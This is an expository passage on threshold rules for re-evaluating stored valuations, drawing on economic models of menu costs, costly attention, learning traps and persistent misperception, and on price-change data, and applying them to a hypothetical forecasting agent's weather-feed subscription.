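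To explain this, Stevens builds a model in which a firm pays a fixed cost to draw up a policy, which is a short list of prices. The firm then uses one rough signal to choose a price from the list and another to decide whether the list is out of date. One reading is that headquarters sets the policy and the branches apply it. Prices change often in this model, but they respond to economy-wide monetary shocks no faster than if each policy contained a single price.

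The forecasting agent might similarly store two valuations of the feed, say $1,000 for the storm season and $600 for the rest of the year. It would then switch figures twice a year without calculating a new one. To detect a re-evaluation, an evaluator should look for a number the agent has not used before, or for a run of the comparison.

In a 2014 version of the paper, Stevens reports that the rate at which firms replaced their policies rose from about 3 per cent to above 4 per cent during the Great Recession, while the rate of price changes stayed the same. Firms apparently reacted to uncertainty by reconsidering simple plans more often, which price changes alone would not have revealed. Costain and colleagues dispute part of this and argue that firms returning to individual remembered prices fit the data better than firms following whole plans.

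### Misjudging volatility

An agent has to estimate volatility, σ, before it can set either a band or a schedule, and the same mistake about σ has opposite effects on the two rules. Suppose an agent believes σ is half its true value. If it can see the gap, it sets too narrow a band, because it expects the gap to stay small after each correction. If it must pay to look, it waits twice as long as it should between looks, because it thinks little can have changed.

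The table uses a true volatility of 0.2 and a cost of 0.03 for each re-evaluation.

| Agent | Volatility it believes | Rule it adopts | Re-evaluations a year | Gap when it re-evaluates | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the gap | 0.2 | Acts at ±0.138 | 2.1 | 0.138 | 0.126 |
| Sees the gap | 0.1 | Acts at ±0.097 | 4.2 | 0.097 | 0.158 |
| Pays to look | 0.2 | Looks every 3.3 months | 3.7 | Above 0.21 one time in 20 | 0.219 |
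| Pays to look | 0.1 | Looks every 6.6 months | 1.8 | Above 0.29 one time in 20 | 0.274 |

In both cases the mistake raises the total cost by 25 per cent. The first agent re-evaluates needlessly and has smaller errors than it should. The second looks too rarely, and its larger errors cost more than it saves on looking. An evaluator who worries mainly about large errors should therefore worry about underestimated volatility only if the agent has to pay to look. An agent that faces both costs makes both mistakes, looking half as often as it should and correcting smaller gaps when it does look.

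The mistake is also harder to discover for an agent that pays to look. An agent that sees the gap for free expects to re-evaluate about every 11 months but does so in under three, so it should soon suspect an error. The agent that pays gets only one piece of evidence every 6.6 months. A third of its looks find a gap above 0.145, when it expected only one in twenty to do so, but it may need several looks to tell a wrong estimate from bad luck. *State-Dependent Attention and Pricing Decisions* (2023) includes this problem in its model of the firm. Its price-setters don't know the distribution of the price they are trying to track, and they choose how much to learn about both that distribution and the current value.

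As with the band, doubling σ makes the typical gap 41 per cent larger even if the agent judges σ correctly. In Stevens's richer model, too, a firm in a more volatile market buys more information but still knows less relative to the uncertainty it faces.

### Cheap warning signals

Many agents get some evidence about the gap as a by-product of their work. The forecasting agent sees its own errors every day, and worse results than expected are a reason to look. *Persistent Monetary Non-neutrality in an Estimated Menu-Cost Model with Partially Costly Information* (Bonomo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) works out how a firm should use such evidence when some news about its costs is free and it must pay for the rest. The firm keeps a running estimate of its gap and changes its price when the estimate is large enough, even without a full look. It also tracks the time since its last full look, because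 it becomes less certain every day about the part it cannot see, and eventually it pays for another.

Suppose the agent's error tally is a free signal that captures three quarters of the variance in the feed's fresh value, and the agent can adjust its stored number to match at no cost. The agent then has to pay to look only for the remaining quarter, so the σ in the schedule formula halves. It looks every 6.6 months instead of every 3.3, and its total cost falls by half.

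The drawback of this saving is a slower response to anything the signal doesn't cover, which can now go unnoticed for 6.6 months. Bonomo and colleagues find this effect on a large scale. In the version of their model that best fits US prices, firms see news about their own circumstances for free and pay for news about the whole economy. They change prices often, but mostly in response to their own news, so monetary shocks affect output almost three times as much as in Calvo's model.

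Poor results are a particularly bad guide when a means becomes unnecessary rather than ineffective. In the earlier example, the free service cuts the paid feed's value to $200, but the feed works as well as ever, so no result is worse than expected. To detect this, the agent would have to notice the free service or make some of its forecasts without the paid feed.

An agent that re-evaluates whenever its errors rise will also respond to false alarms. A month of erratic weather makes every forecast worse, with or without the feed, so the agent will run a test and learn nothing new. The difference between errors with and without the feed is a much better signal than the errors themselves.

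An agent that judges its results against recent experience can also miss a slow decline. If errors grow by 1 per cent a month and the agent compares each month with the one before, no month looks unusual, yet after two years the errors are 27 per cent larger. An agent that overrates its signal waits too long to look, just as it would if it underestimated volatility. If the tally captures only a quarter of the variance but the agent believes it captures three quarters, it will look every 6.6 months when it should look every 3.8.

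## When the re-evaluation never comes

All the agents described so far eventually re-evaluate, either because the gap reaches the edge of the band or because their uncertainty grows until another look is worthwhile. In other models, an agent can reason correctly, pursue its own ends and still keep a wrong valuation forever. It may feel too sure of the valuation to check it, or its own choices may stop producing evidence against it.

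### Too familiar to think about

Ilut and Valchev, in *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, model an agent that sees every relevant fact about its situation but doesn't know the best response. It can improve its answer by reasoning, which takes effort. Each bout of reasoning produces a noisy estimate of the best action in the current situation, and the agent remembers both the estimate and the situation. In a new situation, it forms a starting estimate without further effort from the estimates it remembers, giving most weight to those from similar situations.

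The agent then decides whether to reason further. Let v₀ be the variance of its starting estimate, which measures how wrong the agent thinks it may be, and let v be the variance after reasoning. A poor action causes a quadratic loss, and reasoning costs κ for each unit of ln(v₀/v), a measure of the information gained. The agent therefore minimises

v + κ ln(v₀/v)

The slope of this expression is 1 − κ/v, so the best v is κ. If v₀ is above κ, the agent reasons until its uncertainty falls to κ, and gives the new conclusion a weight of 1 − κ/v₀. If v₀ is κ or less, it doesn't reason. With κ = 1, an agent whose uncertainty starts at 4 gives its new conclusion 75 per cent of the weight, while an agent whose uncertainty starts at 0.9 acts on memory alone.

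This threshold rule applies to the agent's uncertainty, not its actual error. The agent therefore does nothing about a badly wrong valuation if it is confident in it, even though it would think hard about a nearly correct one it was unsure of.

In Reis's model, the agent eventually re-evaluates because the fresh value keeps changing and the agent grows less certain of it every day. In Ilut and Valchev's model, the best response to a given situation never changes and the agent forgets nothing, so it is as confident after a year without reasoning as it was before.

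Suppose the forecasting agent worked out what to pay for the weather feed in a mild January and again in a stormier February, and the weather in March is somewhere between the two. Ilut and Valchev prove that, if the two earlier situations were similar enough, the agent is more confident about a situation between them than about either one, because both earlier conclusions are relevant to it. The agent will therefore decide what to pay in March without running the comparison. It would run the comparison again in an unprecedented heatwave.

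In the model, the launch of a free rival service would also count as a new situation, because the agent sees everything that matters. Real agents may describe their situations more narrowly. An agent that searches its notes for months with similar weather and a similar budget would find a close match and keep paying.

Field studies show a similar pattern. Ilut and Valchev cite Tyre and Orlikowski, who found that firms adopting new technology think hard about how to use it at first, soon settle into habits, and rethink those habits only after a disruption such as a machine breakdown. Other studies find that people who move house reconsider how they travel. This evidence fits the model, but an ordinary fixed cost of deciding could also explain why people act only after large shocks.

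### How a learning trap holds an agent

Ilut and Valchev use the term "learning trap" for a state in which the agent has stopped reasoning and its own behaviour keeps it from starting again. A trap requires that the agent's uncertainty be below κ in some situation and that its behaviour bring it back to that situation after small disturbances. The agent then meets only familiar situations, so it never becomes uncertain enough to reconsider its behaviour.

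If actions have no effect on the situation, agents still stop reasoning, but their remaining mistakes are random and average out across a large group. When actions do affect the situation, some mistakes lead the agent into unfamiliar situations, where it reconsiders and corrects them. Mistakes that keep the agent in its current situation persist. A group can therefore end up with systematic errors even though no member started with a bias. For example, an agent that overvalues the feed may spend its entire data budget every month and so never have to decide what to do with a surplus.

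The paper applies this to households that have random incomes, earn interest on savings and cannot borrow. They know exactly how much money they have but not how much to spend. Two kinds of mistake survive:

- Some households spend too much, run their savings down to nothing and stay there. Having no savings becomes their familiar situation.
- Others have savings but adjust their spending too strongly. They spend too much of each windfall and cut back too far after a bad year, which keeps returning their wealth to the same level.

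In the simulation, 71 per cent of households are in a trap at any time. Each year 6.9 per cent of untrapped households enter one, and only 0.8 per cent of trapped households leave. The model also replaces 2 per cent of households a year with heirs who must reason from scratch. Without these heirs, the same entry and exit rates would leave about 90 per cent of households trapped.

| | Data | Model with costly reasoning | Same model, best response known |
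|---|---|---|---|
| Households with assets below two months' income | 23% | 22% | 0.7% |
| Share of an extra dollar spent, all households | 0.2–0.6 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Share of an extra dollar spent, richest fifth | 0.1–0.2 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Fall in spending when a temporary income ends | 10.7% | 9.8% | 0.01% |
| Wealth inequality (Gini coefficient, from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Ilut and Valchev chose κ to match the spending of the richest fifth, so the match in that row does not test the model. The results for poor households are better evidence, because the model matches them without being fitted to them.

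The fall in spending is the most relevant result for stored valuations. Unemployed people know when their benefits will run out, yet they save little beforehand. In the model, this happens because their situation stays familiar until the money stops. An agent could similarly learn in March that a free rival to its feed will launch in June, and do nothing until June.

In the model, making mistakes more harmful to households near zero savings reduces the share with few assets only slightly, from 22 to 18 per cent. But the traps depend on the kind of mistake. When households know the best response but make random slips in carrying it out, the errors average out and no traps form.

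### Adding experience

The households in that model learn only by thinking, but in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (Ilut and Valchev, 2024), the agent also learns from results. It estimates the value of each action in each situation, meaning the total discounted benefit of taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. Suppose it believes its latest choice was worth 100 in total, of which 95 comes from the position it has now reached, so it should have received a benefit of 5. If it received only 3, it revises its estimates, which takes no mental effort. It can also get further evidence about the same values by reasoning, which does take effort.

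As before, the agent reasons only when its uncertainty is above a threshold. It also sometimes experiments with actions that look inferior, and does so more when it is less certain. This gives it an extra reason to think, because being surer of the values lets it spend less time on options that look worse. It reasons and experiments less as its confidence grows.

Experience could free an agent from a trap, because the agent occasionally tries alternatives as long as any uncertainty remains. But the agent sees results only for actions it has taken. If it has renewed the feed every month, it has a long record of forecasts with the feed and none without it. The paper describes this framework but doesn't simulate it, so it doesn't estimate how many agents would stay trapped.

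### When choices stop producing evidence

An agent can fail to learn from results even when learning costs nothing. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study an agent that repeatedly chooses a quantity x and sees an outcome equal to α + βx plus random noise. The agent knows the relationship has this form and updates its beliefs correctly. It has to learn both the baseline α and the slope β, and can tell them apart only if x varies enough.

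Suppose the feed's supplier sells access to weather stations one at a time. Each station costs more than the last, with the fiftieth costing $5 a month and the hundredth $10. The agent believes that its forecasts would earn $1,000 a month without any stations and that each station adds $10, so it buys 100. In fact, the forecasts would earn $1,500 without stations, and each station adds $5. Either way, the forecasts would earn $2,000 a month with 100 stations, so the agent's earnings never surprise it, although it would be about $125 a month better off with 50 stations.

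Planning again from the same beliefs would not help, because the agent would again value the 100 stations at $1,000. Its gap, as threshold rules define it, is therefore zero. A re-evaluation would reveal the error in those beliefs only if the agent gathered new evidence, for instance by making some forecasts with fewer stations.

Kaji and colleagues show why an agent that keeps adjusting its purchases doesn't produce enough of this evidence by accident. The agent learns about the slope from an observation only to the extent that x differs from the average of its past choices. When the difference is small, the slope estimate hardly changes, so neither does the next choice. Random noise makes the difference larger in some periods and smaller in others, by a percentage of its current size. The difference therefore tends to shrink, since a 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent fall leaves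 only 75 per cent of the original amount.

They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the agent has no chance of learning the true slope. The main conditions are that the agent's choices vary smoothly with its beliefs, and that these choices change even when a new slope estimate leaves the predicted outcome the same.

In a simulation, 2,000 advertisers started with identical beliefs, centred on the truth. After 5,000 rounds, their estimates had almost stopped moving. Chance alone had led 56 per cent to overestimate their baseline sales and underestimate the effect of advertising, and the other 44 per cent to make the opposite mistake.

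Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, find that even an agent that plans ahead can keep a mistaken estimate if it gives the future any less weight than the present. As the agent becomes more confident, the value of another experiment falls too low to justify the variation the experiment would need. In one simulation with a true slope of 1, agents that started out fairly confident in a slope of 0.5 had a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 rounds, and those that started at 1.5 had a median of 1.36. These agents were quite impatient, giving each round 60 per cent of the weight of the one before, but the theorem covers any degree of impatience.

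In the examples of advertising, pricing and inflation control, the agent is certain from the start that it will end up with a wrong slope, yet its policy is still the best one available. Only an infinitely patient agent can learn the truth without giving up anything it cares about.

### A fixed cost of changing course

A supplement to Part II deals with an agent that changes its choice only when the gain exceeds a fixed cost. This agent updates its beliefs for free, so the cost resembles a menu cost and not an observation cost. The theorem assumes that:

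- the true relationship is linear and never changes;
- the noise and the agent's initial beliefs follow normal distributions, and those beliefs rule nothing out;
- the available choices lie within fixed limits;
- the agent follows a definite rule, without randomising, under which every change raises some continuous measure of expected benefit by at least a fixed amount K.

The last condition covers an agent that faces a fixed cost for each change, whether it plans ahead or considers only the current period. It also covers approximate versions of both kinds of agent, provided their choices fall short of the best one by less than the fixed cost.

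Kaji and colleagues prove that, with probability one, such an agent changes its choice only a finite number of times and ends up with a wrong slope. In the proof, the agent's beliefs converge over time, though not necessarily to the truth, so the expected benefit of each choice converges too. After some date, every change must raise the expected benefit, measured at the agent's final beliefs, by at least K/2. If the best and worst choices differ by 10 on that measure and K is 1, the agent can make at most 20 more changes. After its last change, it repeats the same choice for ever and learns only what that choice produces.

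The theorem rules out perfect learning, but it doesn't show how large the error in the slope will be or that the agent will make bad decisions. If the agent varied its choices widely at the beginning, the error may be negligible. Even a large error may be harmless, since an agent that is right to keep the feed forever loses nothing by misjudging its exact value.

An agent that picks from a short list of options, such as keeping or dropping the feed, ends up in the same position even without a fixed cost. This holds only if the agent chooses optimally and exact ties between options have zero probability.

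The theorem does not cover two other kinds of adjustment cost, which may lead to different behaviour. If the cost rises with the square of the change, very small changes cost almost nothing, so the agent can go on adjusting forever. If the cost is proportional to the size of the change, there is an inaction band, but the agent may keep following the band's edge as it moves.

Assuming a fixed truth is more restrictive for stored valuations, because a feed's real contribution may keep changing. When it does, the agent's beliefs need not settle, and the limit on the number of changes no longer follows. The result is therefore most relevant to a means whose worth is stable but which the agent misjudged at the start.

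### Who gains when the agent doesn't look

A supplier that benefits from an outdated valuation has good reason to avoid prompting a re-evaluation. Suppose the feed costs $750 a month and its fresh value has fallen to $500, but the agent's stored valuation is still $1,000. If the agent re-evaluated, it would cancel, because $500 is below the exit trigger of $594 calculated earlier. If the supplier raises the price to $800 and the agent pays without re-evaluating, the supplier gains $50 a month. If the increase prompts a re-evaluation, the supplier loses $750 a month. Ignoring the supplier's running costs, the increase is worthwhile only if the chance of prompting a re-evaluation is below about 6 per cent.

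A price cut could be risky too, since an unusually low price is also unfamiliar. The supplier may be safest leaving its price alone even when its own costs change. Ilut and Valchev don't model such a supplier, but any trigger that responds to visible change creates this incentive. The managers Zbaracki and colleagues studied kept prices unchanged for a similar reason, to avoid reopening negotiations.

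If the supplier raises the fee, it may do it in small steps. An agent that compares each bill only with the previous one can miss these increases, just as it can miss a slow rise in its errors. An agent that compares each bill with the fee at its last re-evaluation will eventually notice. The supplier could also leave the fee unchanged and save money on something the agent doesn't monitor, for example by updating the readings less often.

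A rival supplier has the opposite incentive, and it may not need to offer much. In one of Ilut and Valchev's experiments, households receive an unexpected one-off payment from the government. Even if the payment is small, they treat the stimulus programme as a new situation and rethink their spending. The amount they spend out of an extra dollar falls from 30 cents to 22 cents. A free trial or an unusual kind of offer might similarly make an agent reconsider a feed that it would otherwise renew automatically.

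### Telling a trap from a wide band

The weather feed's band of 45 log points implied an average wait of about four years. Anyone watching for one year would probably see no re-evaluation, just as they would with a trapped agent. The two agents respond differently to the passage of time, larger errors and cheaper computation.

| | Wide band | Trap from familiarity | Trap from lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
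| Why the agent does nothing | The gap is too small to justify the cost | It has too little doubt to justify more thought | Its results match its predictions |
| As time passes | The gap eventually reaches the edge | Nothing changes unless the agent forgets | Its beliefs settle further |
| If the error grows | It re-evaluates sooner | Nothing changes if the situation still looks familiar | Nothing changes if results still match predictions |
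| If thinking becomes cheaper | The band narrows | It tolerates less doubt, so it may start thinking again | It reaches the same answer from the same data |
| What releases it | Waiting, or a large enough shock | An unfamiliar situation, or a rule that reduces its confidence over time | Varied choices, or data from elsewhere |

A rule that makes conclusions less certain as they age restores the guarantee in Reis's model that the agent will eventually re-evaluate them. Suppose the agent's uncertainty is 0.5 and it reasons when uncertainty exceeds 1. If it adds 0.1 for every month since it last reasoned, it will reason again after about five months, even if nothing visible has changed.

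An agent that lacks evidence needs to act differently some of the time to get it. Its operator could require it to make forecasts without the feed on one randomly chosen day in 20. If the feed is worth $1,000 a month, this costs about $50 a month and provides about 18 test days a year. The tests have to continue at a reasonable rate. If the agent halves their number every year as it grows more confident, it will collect only about 36 test days, however long it runs. Data from another agent that doesn't use the feed could serve the same purpose without making the agent's forecasts less accurate.

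Releasing the agent doesn't undo what happened while it was trapped. After the stimulus payment, households had a better idea of how much to spend, but many still had almost no savings, and those households account for nearly all of the remaining 0.22. Similarly, an agent that learns its feed is worth only $500 may already have cancelled the alternatives and would have to pay to reconnect them.

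## What price data show about threshold behaviour

Prices provide the largest body of data on whether real decision-makers follow threshold rules. Statistical agencies and researchers have recorded millions of prices month by month.

The plain menu-cost model, with one fixed cost and a gap the firm can see, predicts that small price changes are rare, because the firm does nothing until the gap reaches the edge of the band. It also predicts that the most outdated prices change first and that a large shock brings a burst of changes. Calvo's model, in which firms reset prices at random dates, differs on all three predictions.

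| | Strict threshold | Random dates |
|---|---|---|
| Size of price changes | All the same distance, from the edge back to the reset point | Mostly small, with a few very large |
| Kurtosis of price changes | 1 | 6 |
| Size of a change after a long wait | Same as after a short wait | Larger |
| Chance of a change when the gap is large | Certain at the edge | Same as for any other gap |
| Number of changes after a large common shock | Jumps | Stays the same |

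Kurtosis is higher when very small and very large price changes are common. The kurtosis figures are based on the assumption that the best price follows a random walk with no trend.

### The energy shock of 2022

In *Large shocks travel fast*, Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara (2024) used daily prices from the websites of 58 food retailers in six European countries and the United States. Before 2022, these retailers changed each price 1.9 times a year on average. After energy costs surged, the frequency more than doubled in every country.

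In Calvo's model, a cost shock makes price changes larger but not more frequent. The model therefore predicts too little inflation just after the shock and too much later.

Cavallo and his co-authors model a firm that chooses its chance of changing a price, ℓ, which takes effort equal to (κℓ)^γ. If γ is close to 1, the firm follows a strict band, and if γ is very large, it behaves as in Calvo's model. γ can be inferred from the kurtosis of price changes, which was between 2.1 and 2.9 in the seven countries before 2022, implying a γ of 1.9 to 3.4. At those values, the chance of a change rises steadily as the price moves away from its best level in either direction, with no jump at the edge of a band.

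They then raised costs in the model by 20 per cent, a cautious figure given that farm production costs rose by 36 per cent in the United States in 2022 and input costs by 31 per cent in Europe. The frequency of price changes rose about as much in the model as in the shops. This was a fairly demanding test, because the model's settings came entirely from data before the shock. However, firms in the model passed the higher costs on to customers faster than the shops did. Smaller shocks also had large effects in the model, where a 15 per cent rise in costs doubled the frequency of price changes and a 10 per cent rise increased it by half.

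Montag and Villar (2026), in *Post-Pandemic Price Flexibility in the U.S.*, found a similar pattern in the data behind the US consumer price index. In the typical spending category, the share of prices that changed each month rose from about 10 per cent before the pandemic to just over 20 per cent in early 2022, then fell to about 13 per cent in 2024. The average size of a change, ignoring its direction, stayed close to 10 per cent throughout. A threshold rule implies this combination because shocks affect how many prices reach the edge of the band, and the width of the band determines how far each price then moves.

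The standard menu-cost model underpredicted this rise, however. Montag and Villar's version, fitted to data from 1988–2019, predicted an increase of only a few percentage points. It also predicted fewer price cuts during the inflation, but cuts became slightly more common. To match the average frequency of price changes after 2020, Montag and Villar had to lower the menu cost from 1.9 to 1.6 per cent of revenue and increase the volatility of firms' individual shocks from 3.8 to 4.4 per cent. The adjusted model still did not reproduce the swings within the period.

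### Responses to rises and falls

Bunn, Anayi and colleagues (2024), in *How Curvy is the Phillips Curve?*, studied two large surveys of firms in the United Kingdom and the United States. In one experiment, they asked each firm how it would adjust its prices after a hypothetical change in sales of up to 20 per cent, and then after an equal one in the opposite direction. Firms would raise prices after a rise in sales but hardly change them after a fall. In a similar experiment on costs, firms would pass on 60 per cent of an increase within a year, but only 20 per cent of a decrease.

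Economists call this response convex because the curve relating prices to demand gets steeper as demand rises. Hypothetical answers can differ from behaviour, but the firms' records show the same pattern. When sales beat a firm's forecast, the effect on its prices was more than twice as large as when sales fell short.

Bunn and colleagues explain this with a menu-cost model. Under steady inflation, a fixed price gradually becomes too low, so at any time more firms are close to raising their prices than to cutting them. Two further findings support this explanation over limited capacity or rigid wages, which could also make responses convex. The convexity was strong among firms whose prices had risen by more than 4 per cent a year on average, and almost absent among the rest. It also disappeared by the third year, when most firms would have had reason to change their prices anyway.

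An agent whose feed is steadily losing value should also respond more readily to bad news than to good news. Suppose the edge of its band is at 13.8 log points and it already overvalues the feed by 10. A further fall of 4 log points in the fresh value would trigger a re-evaluation, but a rise would have to be about 24 log points.

### Too many small changes

Price data give much less support to the prediction that small changes are rare. Klenow and Kryvtsov (2008), in *State-Dependent or Time-Dependent Pricing*, examined US consumer prices in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago from 1988 to the start of 2005. Excluding temporary sales, they found that the median price lasted about seven months and the average change was 11 per cent. Yet 44 per cent of changes were smaller than 5 per cent, 25 per cent smaller than 2.5 per cent, and 12 per cent smaller than 1 per cent. A firm with a single band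 wide enough to explain the average change would never make changes this small.

Some of the small changes are probably errors in the data. Montag and Villar discard changes below 1 per cent in categories where the price-collection method tends to create false ones. In most of the countries that Cavallo and colleagues studied, but not in the United States, price changes cluster around one typical increase and one typical decrease, with few tiny changes in between.

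Differences between products explain another part, since a product with a narrow band has smaller price changes than one with a wide band. But Klenow and Kryvtsov also found many changes that were small compared with the average change in the same narrow product category.

Virgiliu Midrigan proposed that firms spread the cost of changing prices across products. A shop assistant who is already relabelling an aisle can correct a price that is 1 per cent out at almost no extra cost. An agent that revalues ten data sources in one planning session works in the same way. A menu cost that varies over time has a similar effect, because the firm will correct even a small error when the cost is low. An agent would likewise correct small errors overnight if it had spare computing time then.

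Klenow and Kryvtsov's data on the age of prices are more favourable to thresholds. For a given item, a change after ten months was hardly larger than a change after two. If firms changed prices at random dates or on a fixed schedule, the gap between the actual and desired price would keep growing during the wait, so older prices should change by more. But the chance of a change was nearly the same at every age, apart from a spike at 12 months. That fits a threshold less well, because a price the firm has just corrected should not need changing again for a while.

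Klenow and Kryvtsov found the flat hazard only after they separated prices that change often from those that change rarely. In the pooled data, the chance of a change seemed to fall steeply with a price's age, because the prices that had lasted longest were mostly those that rarely change. An evaluator who pools all of an agent's valuations could likewise wrongly conclude that each valuation becomes less likely to change as it ages.

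### The selection effect

Under a threshold rule, the prices that change are the ones furthest from their ideal level. Mikhail Golosov and Robert Lucas showed in 2007 that this selection makes the average price respond quickly to a change in costs. Suppose every firm leaves its price alone while it is within 10 per cent of the ideal, and all costs rise by 1 per cent. Firms whose prices were already 9 to 10 per cent too low now raise them by about 10 per cent, and some firms that were about to cut their prices no longer need to. The average price moves quickly because each of these few firms charges about 10 per cent more than it otherwise would have.

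In the lecture slides *Inflation Dynamics*, Boar (2026) compares three menu-cost models fitted to the same US data. In the Golosov-Lucas version, a 1 per cent monetary shock has only 14 per cent of the total effect on output that it has when firms change prices at random dates. The figure is 36 per cent if the menu cost is sometimes zero and 58 per cent if it varies more widely. Random variation in the cost weakens selection because firms often change prices that were nearly right. The shared costs in Midrigan's 2011 model weaken selection for the same reason.

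Selection limits an agent's error. If the agent does not correct its worst valuations first, some of them can remain uncorrected long after the gap has passed any given size. The next table shows this for the worked example with B = 20 and σ = 0.2. All three agents re-evaluate 2.1 times a year and differ only in when they do so.

| Chance of re-evaluation | Kurtosis of corrections | Average loss a year | Share of time with a gap above 0.138 | Gap exceeded 1% of the time |
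|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inside the band, certain at the edge | 1 | 0.063 | 0% | 0.124 |
| Rises in proportion to the gap | 2.5 | 0.157 | 12% | 0.26 |
| Same for every gap | 6 | 0.379 | 24% | 0.45 |

The average loss is proportional to the kurtosis. If an agent makes N corrections a year and their kurtosis is K, the average squared gap is

Kσ²/(6N)

This holds for any rule that resets the gap to zero, as long as the fresh value follows a random walk with no trend and the chance of re-evaluation depends only on the gap. On average, the fourth power of the gap grows at 6σ² times the squared gap, so the fourth power of the corrections shows how large the gap was beforehand. The kurtosis of 2.1 to 2.9 in the food prices therefore suggests that shops bear two to three times the loss of a perfect threshold rule with the same number of changes, but less than half the loss from changing prices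 at random dates.

Karadi, Schoenle and Wursten (2023), in *Price Selection in the Microdata*, measured price gaps more directly, using US supermarket prices from 2001 to 2012. They compared each price with the average at close competitors, after allowing for permanent differences between stores. The chance of a price change rose linearly with the gap, so the most outdated prices were the most likely to change. But the chance reached only about 40 per cent for prices nearly 50 per cent away from their competitors'. If an agent had a 40 per cent chance each month of re-evaluating a valuation that far off, more than a fifth of these errors would remain after three months.

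The true relationship may be steeper than this. A shop can have good reasons to charge more or less than its rivals, so some of the measured gaps are not pricing errors, and including them would make a sharp threshold look gradual.

Karadi and colleagues also found that after a shock to the whole economy, more prices rose and fewer fell, but the shift was about the same for prices with large and small gaps. They estimate that changes in the set of firms that adjust account for roughly a quarter of the immediate response of the price level, compared with 77 per cent in the Golosov-Lucas model.

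### Why changes become more frequent with inflation

The frequency of price changes has followed inflation for decades. Cotton and Garga, in *The Price-change Statistics We've Weighted For*, trace it in the United States from 1978 to 2024 and find peaks around 1980 and during the pandemic. They also find that individual products changed price more often in 2024 than in 1978, but that the overall frequency was almost the same because consumers had moved their spending towards services, whose prices change rarely. Similarly, an agent could review each kind of valuation more often while its average rate of re-evaluation stayed constant, if it had come to rely more on the kinds it seldom reviews.

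Blanco, Boar and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear Dynamics in Menu Cost Economies?*, found that standard menu-cost models can match either the rise in the frequency of price changes with inflation or the varied sizes of those changes, but not both. In the Golosov-Lucas version, the frequency responds to inflation, but nearly all changes are about the same size. To produce varied sizes, the model needs larger shocks to individual firms and menu costs that vary at random. Firms then change prices mainly because their own circumstances have changed or their menu cost happens to be low, so inflation has little effect on how often they do it.

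The first correction, in *Nonlinear Inflation Dynamics in Menu Cost Economies* (2024), concerns firms that sell many products. In the usual model, customers switch readily between a firm's products, so a wrong price on one of them does a lot of damage. The model can then explain why the firm leaves its prices alone only if menu costs are enormous. In Boar's slides, the highest possible cost is more than ten times the firm's revenue.

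The revised model treats the products as poor substitutes, like coffee and pastries in a café, and lets the firm move resources such as managers' time between them. If coffee is slightly too cheap relative to pastries, the café loses little. It loses much more if all its prices have fallen behind its costs, so inflation becomes a stronger reason to reprint the menu. The highest possible menu cost falls to 63 per cent of revenue, and the model matches both the varied sizes of price changes and the link with inflation.

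This repair may not suit the forecasting agent. If the agent divides a fixed budget among ten feeds and overvalues all of them by 20 per cent, it still ranks them correctly and buys the same ones. Its choices suffer when the errors differ between feeds, and the café can ignore errors of that kind.

The second repair is simpler and gives up selection altogether. In *The Inflation Accelerator* (2026), Blanco and the same co-authors let a firm with many products choose how many prices to change in each period, but not which. The firm can change a share n̄ of its prices for free. If it changes a larger share, n, it pays

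(ξ/2)(n − n̄)²

and chance decides which products are included. If ξ is extremely large, the firm never goes beyond the free share, and the model becomes Calvo's.

When inflation is high, the firm's prices fall behind faster, so the firm gains by changing more of them. Those changes are then mostly increases, which add to inflation and give every firm a further reason to change prices. This feedback is the accelerator in the paper's title. It makes the Phillips curve, the relationship between economic activity and inflation, much steeper when inflation is high. The slope ranges from 0.02 in the 1990s to 0.13 in the 1970s and 1980s, and would have reached only 0.04 without the feedback. Even without letting firms choose which products to reprice, the model matches the US frequency of price changes well until the pandemic, but it misses part of the rise afterwards.

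Blanco and colleagues leave selection out of their model, citing Karadi's work and several other studies that found it to be weak. An agent that followed this model would review more valuations in turbulent times but pick them without regard to their errors. Suppose it holds 100 valuations and reviews 10 a month in quiet times and 20 a month in turbulent ones. A badly wrong valuation has a 53 per cent chance of going unreviewed for six quiet months, and a 26 per cent chance for six turbulent ones. The extra reviews help considerably but still set no limit on the size of the error.

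### When random dates are a good approximation

In *Sticky Prices for Inflationary Economies* (Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City), Adams (2026) solves the menu-cost model for small shocks and compares it with Calvo's, in which firms change prices at random dates. Calvo's model is a good approximation when inflation is low, but when inflation is high the Phillips curve needs one extra variable, the frequency of price changes. This variable has no effect if the long-run inflation rate is zero, because price increases and decreases then roughly cancel out, and a few more of both leave the average price about the same.

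*A Phillips Curve with an Ss Foundation* (2008) had already described the common view that time-dependent models can stand in for state-dependent ones when inflation is stable. It cites Klenow and Kryvtsov, who fitted one model of each kind to recent US data and found that the two behaved very similarly. Golosov and Lucas disputed this view because strong selection makes prices respond much faster than they would if they changed at random dates.

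These results describe averages over many firms and depend on differences between firms cancelling out, which cannot happen for a single price. In the worked example, re-evaluating at random dates causes six times the average loss of using a strict threshold, even though the fresh value has no trend. An evaluator could therefore use Calvo's model for a large group of agents in quiet times, but not for a single agent.

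Data on individual firms do show a range in which the gap between actual and desired prices hardly affects whether a firm changes its price. *Does the Phillips Curve Steepen When Costs Surge?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes a study that estimated this gap for thousands of Belgian manufacturers. The chance of a price change was fairly stable while the gap was within about 10 per cent in either direction. At larger gaps the chance rose, and firms passed on nearly twice the usual share of a cost change. In the second quarter of 2022, when costs jumped most, the share of firms changing their prices nearly doubled.

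### What carries over to an agent

Scraped food prices, official US data and Belgian company records provide good evidence that prices correct quickly after a large shock, but "quickly" can still mean months. When the food retailers doubled their rate of price changes from 1.9 a year, the average wait fell from about six months to three. Even at the peak of US inflation, nearly four fifths of prices in the typical category did not change in a given month.

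The firms also learned of the shock without having to look for it, because higher energy costs appeared on their bills and were widely reported. An agent may get no such notice, for example when a free rival makes the weather feed unnecessary and the agent has to spend resources to find out. The evidence from 2022 is therefore most relevant to shocks that show up in something the agent already monitors.

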